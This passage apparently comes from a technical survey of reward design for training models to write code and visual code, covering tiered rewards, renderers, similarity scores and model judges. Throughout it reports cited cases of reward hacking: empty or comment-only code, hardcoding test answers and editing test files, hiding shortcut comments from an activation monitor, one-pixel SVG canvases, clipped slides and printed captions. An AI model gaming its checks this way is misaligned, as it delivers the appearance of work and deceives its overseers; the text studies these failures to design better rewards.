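The guarantee holds only if the final potential is the same however the episode ends, for instance if it is always set to zero. Otherwise the agent gets more reward for finishing with fewer diagnostics, which it can easily do by deleting the faulty code. Zhang also notes that the penalty for tool errors falls outside the standard form and may change which policy is best. Under another rule, a fall in diagnostics counts only if both measurements cover the same part of the project, so the agent can't get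 reward by switching to a cleaner file.

More fundamentally, the guarantee preserves the best policy for a separate reward that measures success at the task. Zhang says clearly that the diagnostics are meant to supplement such a reward. Someone would still have to supply that reward for the login screen.

The paper presents a design, software that implements it, and proofs about how the reward behaves. One proof shows that, when γ is 1, a step that makes nothing worse and causes no tool error never gets a negative reward. The paper reports no training results, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn faster this way.

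### Correctness first, then speed

Tiers can also continue above "correct". Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained a model to make programs faster. Each task came with a slow but working program, an expert's fast version and a set of tests. Speed is meaningless for a program that gives the wrong answer, so they arranged the rewards as a staircase:

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
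| No program in the reply | −0.05 |
| Didn't compile | 0 |
| Compiled but didn't run successfully | 0.05 |
| Ran but gave a wrong answer | 0.10 |
| Correct | at least 0.15, more if faster |

A correct program earns the fraction it closes of the running-time gap between the slow version and the expert's, plus 0.16 for beating the slow version and 0.10 for matching the expert's. If the slow version takes ten seconds and the expert's takes two, a correct program that takes four earns 0.75 + 0.16 = 0.91. Measuring against the gap makes one millisecond saved on a quick task comparable with several seconds saved on a slow one.

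The lower steps are small, but GRPO's rescaling can make them large. The team sampled eight programs per task. If seven don't compile and one compiles but crashes, the crashing program gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct program in a group would get under a pass-or-fail reward.

Jing and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,413 tasks and tested it on 306 others from different families. They also trained versions with simpler rewards:

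| Reward used in training | Correct | Correct and faster than the slow version |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% |
| RLPF without the failure steps | 39.5% | 31.0% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% |

The case for rewarding speed is fairly good. RLPF and the correctness-only reward produced similar numbers of correct programs, but 15% of RLPF's correct programs were no faster than the slow version, compared with 37% for the correctness-only reward.

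Removing the failure steps lowered correctness by 15 points, but this is weaker evidence for them than it looks, because the correctness-only reward also had no failure steps and still reached 50.0%. All the variants used the same random seed, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't establish that each part is necessary.

Much of the gain came from the model learning to return a complete file that compiled and had the required form. The paper's counts of the remaining failures disagree. In one, compile failures fall from 266 to 131, while in another, compile and run failures together fall from 225 to 90. On either count, the model's code still often failed before its speed could be measured.

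The same stepped reward suits visual code. A check that the code renders replaces the lower steps, and the quality of the picture replaces speed.

### Code that runs and does nothing

A nearly empty program is the easiest kind to get past a compiler. *CodeDance* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a model submitting one. The models in the study answer questions about images and can write Python to crop a picture, mark objects or calculate something. One experiment used a reward from earlier work that gave points for every successful run of the code when the final answer was right. In a log from that experiment, a model submitted a snippet containing only a comment that the task needed no code. Python skips comments, so the snippet ran without error, and the log recorded a tool success rate of 1.0 and a total score of 1.8.

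This is one logged example, and the paper doesn't report how often it happened. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the model trained with a bonus for successful runs used more turns per question (2.26 against 1.42) and was slightly less accurate (65.6% against 66.8%) than a model rewarded only for correct, well-formatted answers.

Song and colleagues replaced the bonus with one that depends on difficulty. It is largest when most of the rollouts for a question are wrong, and becomes a small penalty when more than about 85% are right. A separate penalty applies to code that fails. Average accuracy rose to 68.1%. But code still counts as successful if it runs, so an empty snippet on a hard question could receive the bonus.

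A rule against comment-only code would be easy to write, but a model could get around it just as easily, for instance by setting a variable and never using it. Stricter languages don't solve this. Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, has one of the most demanding type checkers in use. Yet a model that is trained to translate theorems into Lean, and rewarded when the result passes the checker, can translate every theorem as the statement `True`, which the checker always accepts.

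### Adding tests moves the problem

Unit tests rule out the blank program because they require particular outputs, but a model can produce those outputs without solving the problem. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems with GRPO and rewarded it only for passing tests whose inputs and answers it could see. They kept twelve further tests per problem hidden. On new problems, 82–91% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were shortcuts, such as code that recognized the example inputs and printed the expected answers. Only 3–6% of all attempts used no shortcut and also passed the hidden tests.

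The team had invited this by writing in the prompt that recognizing the examples and printing their answers counted as success. When they removed that permission and tested the model without the reinforcement learning, it took a shortcut in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. So the high figures show that a reward based on visible tests can reinforce shortcuts suggested in the prompt, and ordinary training might produce far fewer.

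Telling the model to pass "by any means necessary" made much less difference when it could edit the test file. It took shortcuts in 16.3% of attempts with those words in the prompt and in 19.5% without them. Nearly all of these shortcuts involved changing the tests.

Jiang and colleagues then added a penalty from a monitor, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while it writes and estimates whether it is taking a shortcut. With a strong enough penalty, shortcuts fell to 1–5% of passing solutions, and honest solutions that passed the hidden tests rose to 16–17% of attempts. Another 9–12% of attempts were honest but failed the hidden tests after passing the visible ones, which didn't cover enough to catch their errors.

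The results depended heavily on the type of monitor. When the penalty came from a classifier based on word frequencies, the model learned to leave out the comments that revealed its shortcuts, and shortcuts rose back to 46% of passing solutions in training. Another monitor read the model's activations at a fixed answer of "Yes" to the question of whether it had responded truthfully. In ten long runs with that penalty, the share of attempts that ended with an empty solution file rose from 41% to 90%, probably because the monitor penalized honest code too heavily. A version of this monitor trained on more complete labels avoided this problem.

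## Turning code into the picture that gets scored

Unlike a compiler, which reads code as text, a visual judge needs a picture. A renderer produces it by loading the policy's code, waiting for it to draw something and taking a screenshot. For web code, the renderer is usually a headless browser, which runs without a visible window under the control of a script. The choices of font, screen size and screenshot timing can each change the reward.

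### Running code that nobody has read

A program generated by the policy might delete files, contact an outside server or run forever, so developers run it in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage. The browser in *ReLook* has no access to the network or the machine's files. It also blocks risky functions, such as those that open new windows, and stops any page that exceeds a time limit. A page that produces no valid screenshot gets zero reward, a rule known as a render gate. The share of pages that rendered properly rose from about 40% at the start of training to about 80% by the end.

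A program sometimes fails because the sandbox crashed. If such failures scored zero, training would discourage good code. *GLM-5* records why each of its coding agents' samples failed and discards those that failed because of a crash. If more than half of a GRPO group remains, it repeats valid samples to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it drops the whole group. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains agents to use live websites, keeps similar records and can blacklist sites that are repeatedly unreachable.

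### Fonts, images, screen size and timing

If the code for the login screen with three stacked buttons requests a font that the renderer doesn't have, the renderer substitutes another. Wider letters may push a button's label onto a second line, which makes the button taller and moves everything below it. *GeoSVG-RL* (2026) renders its diagrams in a real browser because the coordinates in the code don't determine how much space text takes up.

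Missing images can also shift a layout. For *WebRenderBench*, Lai and colleagues collected real company home pages and replaced images they couldn't store locally with different local images of the same proportions to preserve the layout. They told the models to write a placeholder name for every image, then substituted local files.

The width of the browser window determines where lines wrap and whether buttons fit side by side. Lai and colleagues open each page in a window of 1920 by 1080 pixels, then extend the height until the whole page fits in one screenshot. *AeSlides* (Pan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a window 1280 pixels wide and only 10 pixels high, probably because a browser reports a page as at least as tall as its window. In a window 720 pixels high, a half-empty slide would measure 1280 by 720, the standard 16:9 shape. In the 10-pixel-high window, the browser reports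 the height the content needs.

A screenshot taken too early may show a blank page, but waiting longer slows training. Pan and colleagues take about three seconds to render each slide, and one pass through their training data requires around 50,000 slides. A single browser would need about 42 hours, so they render many slides at once on a separate server. In *CogEvol* (2026), which trains a model to write slides and interactive lessons, computing the reward takes most of the running time.

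### Why the picture must be the same each time

The *visual regression testing* documentation for Vitest, a software-testing tool, warns that the same page looks different on different machines, mainly because of fonts but also because of graphics drivers and browser versions. A person might not notice these differences, but if they change the score slightly, GRPO's rescaling can give that tiny gap as much weight as a large one.

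If the policy writes the same login screen four times and one copy scores slightly lower because its font loaded late, training pushes the probability of the same code both up and down. Such errors may average out across many prompts, but they add noise, and the policy can learn any consistent quirk of the renderer.

*ReLook* uses local copies of fonts and images, and fixed seeds for timers and animations. *RULER* (2026), which trains models to write vector graphics, draws everything with one version of one program, at 512 by 512 pixels on a white background. Fixing the version is sensible because an update can change the picture. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) tested a common workaround for drawing right-to-left text in charts and found that it got worse when the charting library Matplotlib moved from version 3.10.8 to 3.11.0. The new version reversed text that the workaround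 had already reversed, and no error message appeared. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable. *CogEvol* re-scores all its baselines whenever its reward changes.

### The one-by-one canvas

A policy that controls the renderer's settings can exploit even a perfectly consistent renderer. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reproduce pictures as SVG, a format that describes a drawing as shapes with coordinates. An SVG file can declare a `viewBox`, the range of coordinates its canvas covers. The system originally rendered each picture at the size given by its `viewBox`, then resized the target to match.

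A model in training learned to declare tiny canvases, such as `viewBox="0 0 1 1"`, which shrank both pictures until there was almost nothing left to compare.

To see why this pays, take a target of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of one model in the study. Say its left half is black and its right half white, and the policy draws it the wrong way round. Shrinking replaces each block of pixels with its average colour:

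| Size of both pictures | Pixels compared | Pixels that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 50,176 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 0 |

A rendered drawing can differ from its target at every pixel, yet become identical to it when both are shrunk to a single mid-grey pixel. If the images are compared at that size, the policy receives the maximum score for a completely wrong drawing.

Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the size and proportions of the reference image. A one-by-one `viewBox` now changes only the coordinate units. The renderer stretches the canvas over all 50,176 pixels, so the mistakes are visible again.

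### Three levels of reward for slides

*GLM-5* is trained to write slides as web pages, usually with no target picture to copy. Its reward instead checks general properties of a good slide at three levels:

| Level | What the system examines | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The source code | Whether it can be parsed; positions, spacing, colours and type; invented or repeated images |
| 2 | The page running in a browser | The width, height and position of each element |
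| 3 | The finished picture | Abnormal areas of empty space |

During training, the model learned to meet the geometric requirements without improving the layout, by cutting off content that didn't fit and manipulating the spacing.

Imagine a slide 1280 pixels wide with 1000 pixels' worth of text. The model can add this style:

```css
.slide { height: 720px; overflow: hidden; }
```

A check on the source finds a height of 720 pixels, which is correct for 16:9. The screenshot also has the right shape and may look tidy, but the last 280 pixels of text are missing. The browser records the height of the box (720) separately from the height of the content inside it (1000), so a check that compares the two detects the missing text. The browser also records where each piece of text begins and ends, so a spacing check can distinguish a huge margin from content.

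Measured values are harder to fake than declared ones, but the *GLM-5* team still had to keep refining the renderer to close loopholes. Pan and colleagues, most of them at Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5, describe this work in more detail. Their model also used `overflow: hidden`, along with `min-height`, which pads a short slide to the required height. They now strip both from the code before measuring a slide's shape, so the content takes up its natural size.

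The model also evaded the check for empty space, which looks for large areas where neighbouring pixels barely vary, by adding textured backgrounds, which vary everywhere. The team responded by removing background images and slightly blurring the picture before measuring it. They had tried explicit penalties for such tricks, but the model then quickly abandoned whole styles of layout.

The share of GLM-5's pages that strictly kept to 16:9 rose from 40% to 92%. In human comparisons with the earlier GLM-4.5, its slides had an overall win rate of 67.5%, although the two models differ in much more than their slide training. *AeSlides* gives better evidence about the effect of the reward. Pan and colleagues trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model, with rewards based on measurements of shape, empty space, overlapping elements and visual balance. The share of slides within 5% of the correct shape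 rose from 36% to 85%. When they removed only the shape reward, the share reached just 39%.

People's average rating of the slides rose from 3.31 to 3.56. When the team instead used a vision-language model, GPT-5-mini, to score the screenshots, people's rating reached 3.35 and only 45% of slides had the right shape.

A model can also raise its reward without exploiting the renderer. Pan and colleagues trained a version without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. It got the shape right 95% of the time and earned a higher total reward, but it fell back on a few conservative templates. Each slide scored well individually, and no check measured variety.

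*AeSlides* trains on one slide at a time, while *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026) extends measured rewards to whole presentations. The latter reports gains on five visual measures for both models it trained.

### Scoring layout and style against a target page

If the task is to copy an existing design, the reward can be more specific. Lai and colleagues give a model a screenshot of a web page and ask for code that reproduces it. They open the generated page and the original in a browser and pair visible elements that have similar text, using position and size for elements without text. The code behind the two pages can be completely different.

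The reward is

R = 0.6 · position + 0.2 · alignment + 0.2 · style

For each pair of elements, the position score is

(1 − |Δx| / (W/2)) · (1 − |Δy| / (H/2))

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between the two elements, and W and H are the window's width and height. In a window of 1920 by 1080, a button that is 96 pixels too far right and 54 too low scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it belongs entirely in the upper half of the window but lands entirely in the lower half, it scores zero however small the distance.

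The alignment score measures whether the same number of elements line up along shared axes, so a column of three buttons doesn't match a column of four. Style covers text and background colours, font size and corner rounding. Repeated items, such as links in a menu, count for less than unique ones.

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on 4,000 pages. These are its scores out of 100 on the simplest test pages:

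| Training | Position | Alignment | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 27.4 | 22.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the original code | 4.1 | 11.8 | 11.6 |
| Reward for overlap with the original code | 15.9 | 42.5 | 39.3 |
| Reward for rendered layout and style | 33.1 | 60.1 | 52.8 |

Imitating the original code made the model worse, probably because code from live websites is full of machine-generated names and irrelevant tags. Comparing rendered pages avoids much of that noise.

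The winning model was trained on the same measures that the table reports, so its lead needs some independent support. Three web developers also rated pages from 1 to 10 on layout, style and content. The winning model averaged 5.74, compared with 4.35 for the original model and 5.01 for a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The gains mostly disappear on complicated pages. In the most complex group, the position score rose only from 0.9 to 2.0. The method also needs a finished page to compare against, so it can't score a login screen described only in a written request.

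### What a fixed renderer leaves out

A renderer with one screen size and no network connection makes scores repeatable, but many users will never see the page under those conditions.

A page can look fine at 1920 pixels wide and be unusable on a phone. *Does It Render Everywhere?* (2026) examined AI-generated pages that broke in some environments. A scan of the code found features meant to adapt the layout to the screen in 97.5% of cases, yet many pages still failed. Some lacked the tag that tells a phone what width to use, so the phone drew the desktop page and shrank it. Others hid a menu on small screens without replacing it.

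Developers could take another screenshot in a narrower window, but this would increase rendering time. *WebCoderBench* (2026) emulates an iPhone 12 Pro and checks whether the page scrolls sideways when it shouldn't. This should catch many layout errors, though a resized desktop browser doesn't accurately reproduce a mobile one, according to the documentation for WebdriverIO, a browser-testing tool.

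Training with local images doesn't expose the policy to slow or unreliable networks. The images load almost instantly, so the reward doesn't penalize a page whose enormous photographs would make users wait. The policy also doesn't learn to handle images that fail to load. With the network switched off, a page that depends on a remote code library may fail in training but work for a real user. *WebCoderBench* separately measures how many of a page's resources load successfully.

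**Other languages.** *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* examined charts with labels in Arabic, Persian, Hebrew and Urdu. The numbers behind the charts were correct, but the default software drew the letters in the wrong order or failed to join them properly. When text-recognition software read the labels back, its character error rate ranged from 0.82 for Arabic to 0.98 for Urdu. If a training renderer has this fault, correct code produces an unreadable picture and the policy gets a low score. The fault never shows up if every training prompt is in English.

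## Scoring the picture by similarity

An embedding model such as CLIP can represent a whole picture as a vector. Comparing that vector with the vector of the request or of a reference picture gives the picture a score. This method is more general than the layout reward for copied web pages, which depended on elements that a browser could list and pair. It can score charts, drawings and app screens.

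### From a picture to a number

CLIP's text and image encoders produce vectors of the same length, 512 numbers in one widely used version. The cosine similarity of two such vectors, a and b, is

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| · |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Suppose the encoders produce vectors with only three entries. The text encoder turns a request for a login screen into (3, 4, 0). The image encoder turns a picture of a login screen into (4, 3, 0) and a picture of a weather forecast into (0, 3, 4). All three vectors have length 5, so the login screen scores (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96 and the forecast scores (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48.

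No single entry in a real CLIP vector stands for "three buttons" or "stacked". To match a login screen with its caption during training, the model usually only has to distinguish the screen from pictures of things like cats and mountains, which it can do without learning how the buttons are arranged. A screen with stacked buttons and one with side-by-side buttons can therefore get almost the same score.

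An image and its true caption also only have to score higher than mismatched pairs, so their score can be far below 1. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) found average scores of only 0.32 to 0.34 between images and their own captions in LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion captioned web images.

### Matching the request or matching a reference

A text-to-image score measures how well a picture fits the request. It requires no reference image, and very different designs can all score well. An image-to-image score measures how closely a picture resembles a particular reference. This is a more specific test, but a good design that looks different from the reference scores lower. The two scores also have different scales, so UICoder's filter needed a separate minimum for each.

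The simplest image-to-image measure is pixel distance, the squared difference in colour at each position, averaged over the image. It is exact, but a small shift in the picture can change the score a lot. Suppose the reference is a black vertical line on a white background, one pixel wide and 100 pixels tall. If a copy has the line one pixel too far right, 200 pixels are wrong, 100 where the line is missing and 100 where it shouldn't be. A blank copy has only 100 wrong pixels, so it scores better than the nearly perfect one.

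Embedding models tolerate more differences between pictures. CLIP's image encoder can compare two pictures as easily as a picture and a sentence. DINO is a family of image encoders that learn from pictures without captions. DreamSim joins the vectors from CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 and passes them through one more layer before comparing two pictures by cosine similarity. It was tuned on people's judgements of which pictures look alike, so a reward based on it still depends partly on human ratings.

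### Why CLIP rewards written words

One way to match an image with its caption is to recognize words that appear in both. Lin and colleagues ran text-recognition software over LAION-2B and found text in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the accompanying image, or 30% counting slight misspellings.

When they then painted out the words that a picture shared with its caption, the average CLIP score fell from 0.336 to 0.299. Painting over areas of similar size elsewhere barely changed the score (0.334), so the drop came from losing the words, not from damage to the picture.

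CLIP's preference for printed words also influenced later models. LAION used OpenAI's original CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that scored below 0.28, which favoured images with their captions printed on them. OpenCLIP was trained on the resulting dataset, and Lin and colleagues found that it responded to printed words even more strongly than the original CLIP. UICoder's filter used an OpenCLIP model.

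Text in a picture can even outweigh the rest of the image. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photo that CLIP labels a goose once the word "Goose" appears on it.

### Two remedies for the same exploit

Wu and colleagues had this problem with UICoder's filter. Rodriguez and colleagues met it during reinforcement learning. Besides copying pictures, their system, RLRF (reinforcement learning from rendering feedback), can learn to draw from a written caption. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model that can't take in images, on about 16,000 captions with no example drawings. The model learned to write the caption on the canvas, with code like this:

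```svg
<svg viewBox="0 0 200 200">
  <text x="10" y="100">a purple clipboard</text>
</svg>
```

UICoder addressed this by also comparing the output with a real screenshot. Suppose a screen that prints the request scores 0.45 against the text and 0.55 against the screenshot, while a proper login screen scores 0.38 and 0.80. The printed request scores higher on text alone, but the login screen has the higher average, 0.59 to 0.50. Printing the request still earns some credit, however, and the method needs a reference screenshot for every request.

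Rodriguez and colleagues removed text elements from the code before rendering it. This filter needs no reference, but it also removes legitimate lettering. The login screen's buttons would lose their labels, so the filter suits icons better than interfaces. A policy could also get around the filter by drawing letters as curves, although that is much harder.

They also added a vision-language model's judgement to make the reward less dependent on CLIP. This probably helps, but text in a picture can mislead these models too. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper about household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text in pictures reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%.

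Another option is to use a CLIP model that mostly ignores writing. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced CLIP's sensitivity to writing to a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of the picture. Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads raised accuracy by up to 22 points on pictures containing misleading text and lowered it by less than one point on ordinary pictures. They tested this on image classification, not as a training reward. Such a model would also be bad at checking whether a button is labelled "Email".

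Neither Wu and colleagues nor Rodriguez and colleagues report how often the exploit occurred before and after their fix, so it's hard to say which fix worked better.

### Why CLIP was a weak guide for drawings

Even apart from printed captions, CLIP's scores were of little use to Rodriguez and colleagues for training. Their model drew abstract pictures made of rectangles, spirals and curves, which look nothing like most of the photographs CLIP learned from. If CLIP can't tell a good drawing from a bad one, the difference between the two scores is mostly noise, and training on it doesn't teach the model to draw better.

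The team got a stronger signal from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a generative vision-language model. They asked it yes-or-no questions, such as whether the drawing resembled the description. In a stricter version, they asked whether the match was also clear, accurate and attractive.

After training on photo captions, the average accuracy rating of the model's drawings for such captions rose from 2.74 to 3.65 out of 5, and their CLIP score, multiplied by 100, rose from 22.5 to 24.4. For a version trained on icon captions and tested on icons, accuracy rose from 3.77 to 4.13, but the CLIP score barely changed, from 30.1 to 30.3. The accuracy ratings came from a larger model in the same family as the judge used in training, so some of the gain in accuracy may reflect biases the two models share.

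### RLRF's reward for copying a picture

Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models for RLRF's main task, copying pictures, by first fine-tuning them on 1.7 million pictures paired with their code and then using GRPO. During GRPO, the model wrote 64 programs for each of 32 pictures per step, which made just over a million drawings to render and score over 500 steps. Results kept improving as the number of programs per picture rose from 8 to 64.

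Their version of GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so tiny differences between nearly identical drawings stay tiny.

The total reward is a weighted sum of several parts.

**Pixels.** The system rescales both pictures so that their pixel values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward is then

R_pixel = 1 − (mean squared difference between the rescaled pictures)

with anything below −1 raised to −1. After this rescaling, the mean squared difference always equals 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two pictures. The reward is therefore 2ρ − 1: it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a correlation of 0.5 and −1 for unrelated pictures. It ignores overall brightness and contrast, so a copy of a black drawing in pale grey can still get full marks.

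**Similarity.** The second part uses DreamSim:

R_sim = 1 − 2d

where d is the DreamSim distance, which is 0 for identical pictures. The paper calls d a similarity, but the formula only rewards better matches if it is a distance.

**Edges.** The team also computed both rewards on outlines of the two pictures. For the pixel version, they thickened and blurred the outlines, which should give some credit to a line that is slightly out of place.

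**Length.** The last part discourages long code:

R_len = 1 − ( max(0, L − L_ref/2) / L_ref )²

where L is the number of tokens in the program and L_ref is the number in the reference code. This too can't fall below −1.

Training with these rewards cut the 3-billion-parameter model's pixel error from 9.48 to 4.79. It also shortened the model's programs, which went from about 2,500 tokens longer than the reference code on average to about 200 tokens shorter. VTracer, a conventional tool that traces the shapes in a picture, had a slightly lower error of 4.25, but its code was nearly 13,000 tokens longer than the reference.

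On a separate set of icons, mostly sparse line drawings, the same model's pixel error rose from 5.56 to 6.13 after training, while its DINO similarity improved from 85.9 to 91.2. The drawings' thin lines caused the higher pixel error, as one would expect.

### How much the choice of similarity mattered

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with different parts of the reward:

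| Reward | Pixel error (lower is better) | DINO similarity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 7.48 or 9.48 | 92.6 |
| Pixels | 4.77 | 95.85 |
| Pixel edges | 4.60 | 95.60 |
| Pixels and pixel edges | 4.50 | 95.65 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 95.90 |
| DreamSim edges | 4.85 | 96.00 |
| DreamSim edges, pixel edges and length | 4.75 | 96.00 |
| Everything | 4.55 | 96.00 |

The paper gives two figures for the starting model's pixel error. Whichever is used, every reward reduced the error by a large amount, and the differences between rewards are much smaller. DreamSim alone removed most of the error that the full combination removed, although Rodriguez and colleagues write that it performed poorly. The full combination did not have the lowest pixel error.

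Each row shows the best scores from any point in training, and differences this small may be due to chance. The team's training curves suggest that combining rewards helped the model learn faster. The table supports training on the rendered picture more strongly than it supports any particular way of comparing pictures.

### A bonus for ever shorter code

Another problem was that the length reward favored programs shorter than the reference. If the reference has 1,000 tokens, a program of 1,500 tokens gets 0 and one of 1,000 gets 0.75, even if it is an exact copy. Programs of 500 tokens and of ten tokens both get the full 1.

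In some runs the model wrote shorter and shorter programs until its output became unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to the length reward, which they say keeps rising as programs shrink below half the reference length, but their formula is flat there. Either way, only the rewards for the picture discouraged the model from shortening its programs further.

The team tried giving a reward of −1 to any program under half the reference length. Starting the weight on the reward for short code at 0.1 and raising it gradually worked better. By the time that reward counted for much, the model had already learned to draw reasonably well.

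### Listing the differences instead

Drawings can often tolerate small errors that would ruin a chart. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated chart with a DINO similarity above 0.99 to its reference, even though the generated chart's colour scale, vertical axis and bubble positions were wrong.

DINO's training tends to make it less sensitive to changes that leave the subject of a picture the same, such as a cat moving to the left. In a chart, moving a point to the left changes the data it represents. Like a CLIP score, a DINO similarity score doesn't show which part of the picture is wrong.

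Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to compare two pictures and list the differences. Each entry includes the type of error, its location, a short description and a severity from 1 (minor) to 3 (critical).

The training data combines errors that strong models inserted into correct code for charts, tables and drawings with genuine mistakes from a weaker model. GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI, then described the differences between each pair of rendered pictures. This produced 340,000 examples without human labelling, although the method depends on a proprietary model's ability to spot errors.

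For training with GRPO, the system adds up the severities of all the errors in a picture, s₁ + s₂ + …, to get a total S. The reward is

r = r_render + 1 − S / S_max

where r_render is 1 if the code renders, and S_max is the largest total in the batch for that kind of task. Code that doesn't render gets 0.

Suppose the worst chart in a batch has a total severity of 10. A chart with a missing axis label (severity 2) and a reversed trend (severity 3) has a total of 5 and scores 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the worst chart had a total of 20 instead, the same chart would score 1.75.

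Liu and colleagues also built a test of 1,335 picture pairs. Three proprietary models, including GPT-5-mini, proposed the errors, and reviewers with doctoral-level training settled the final lists. Visual-ERM scored 42.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed and invented errors, compared with 5.3 for the model it started from and 29.5 for a related model with 235 billion parameters. Using GPT-5-mini to propose errors may have helped Visual-ERM a little, but many of Visual-ERM's lists were still incomplete or wrong.

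### Whether DINO's gains were illusory

Liu and colleagues trained policies with each reward and compared the results:

| Task and starting model | Before | DINO reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Charts, VinciCoder-8B | 67.4 | 72.5 | 77.5 |
| Tables, Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Drawings, VinciCoder-8B | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

Visual-ERM did best in every row. The paper describes the DINO reward's rise during chart training as reward hacking and calls the gains illusory, but its own chart results contradict this. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the DINO reward produced a gain of 6.5 points, compared with 8.4 for Visual-ERM. With VinciCoder-8B, a model already fine-tuned for this kind of task, the DINO reward produced about half of Visual-ERM's gain.

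Much of the improvement in chart scores seems to have come from more programs running. On the exact-copy test, 82.2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's programs ran before training, 90.8% after training with DINO and 92.5% after training with Visual-ERM. The benchmark probably gives zero to programs that fail. If so, the average score for charts whose code ran, across both of the benchmark's tests, was about 82.4 before training, 83.5 with DINO and 84.8 with Visual-ERM. The DINO reward taught the model to write code that runs more often and may have slightly improved the charts themselves, while Visual-ERM improved the charts more.

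The criticism is much more plausible for tables, because nearly everything that matters in a table is text, and a model trained with the DINO reward became far worse at transcribing it. When the reward was instead a measure based on the table's markup, that measure rose by only 0.3 points and the overall average fell to 74.8.

The result for drawings is harder to reconcile with RLRF, where DreamSim alone greatly reduced the pixel error. One possible explanation is that VinciCoder-8B already drew well, so the remaining errors may have been too small for DINO to detect. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different models, data and similarity measures.

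A training step took 0.17 hours with Visual-ERM, the larger reward model, and 0.24 hours with a DINO model of 0.3 billion parameters. The DINO system was slower because it had to cut each picture into patches to score it precisely.

The lists of errors are also useful without training. When Qwen3-VL-8B revised its charts three times using Visual-ERM's comments, its average score rose from 69.6 to 77.6, almost as much as it did with reinforcement learning. When it used its own comments instead, the average fell to 65.7.

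### Checking text and colours in the code

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Visual-to-Code Generation via Symbolic Rewards and Reference-Guided Code Optimization*, describe the choice between embeddings and pixels as a "reward alignment paradox". Embeddings are too coarse. A chart with wrong axis labels and shifted points got a CLIP similarity of 0.91, and a web page with wrong prices and product names got 0.94. Pixel distance is too strict, because a small change in a margin can lead to a heavy penalty for an otherwise correct page.

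Their system, UniCoder, keeps the CLIP score and adds a check on individual attributes. A small language model reads the generated code and the reference code, and lists the text and colours in each. The attribute reward is the share of the reference's attributes that also appear in the generated code:

R_attr = (number of generated attributes found in the reference) / (number of attributes in the reference)

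If the reference login screen has the labels "Email", "Google" and "Apple" and one colour, a copy that has "Facebook" instead of "Apple" but is otherwise right scores 3/4. A margin that is two pixels too wide does not change the score.

The check doesn't penalize extra attributes, so a policy could list dozens of colours to improve its chance of including the right ones. It might also count text hidden behind another element as correct, because the small model is given the code but not the picture. Zheng and colleagues don't report either exploit, but a policy might well learn them in a longer or more intense training run.

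The team also trained a version without the attribute reward. Here are some of the results:

| Benchmark score | Original model | Without attribute reward | Full UniCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, overall appearance | 66.8 | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| Drawings, total | 70.7 | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Web pages, colour | 0.855 | 0.870 | 0.908 |
| Web pages, position | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.925 |

The version without it still beat the original model on all 16 of the paper's measures, which is further evidence that training with a coarse similarity score can help. The gains didn't come from CLIP alone, though. When every rollout in a group scored badly, the system replaced the worst one with the reference code, so the policy also learned by imitation.

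The attribute reward further improved every measure. The published prompt asks the small model only for text and colours, so the improvement in position is more surprising than the one in colour. Perhaps a policy that learns to reproduce the right text also puts more of the page's elements in the right place.

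## Vision-language models as judges

Unlike a similarity score, a generative vision-language model can answer questions about a picture, such as whether a login screen's three buttons are stacked and their labels readable, and name the faults it finds. But these models also misread pictures, and their scores can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of a page.

### From a written answer to a reward

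In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write single-page apps in React, a toolkit for web interfaces, and published the full prompts for their judges. The visual judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives the user's request, a screenshot and a rubric, or list of marking criteria. The criteria are whether the app does what the user asked, looks attractive, and has good layout, colours, typography and overall user experience.

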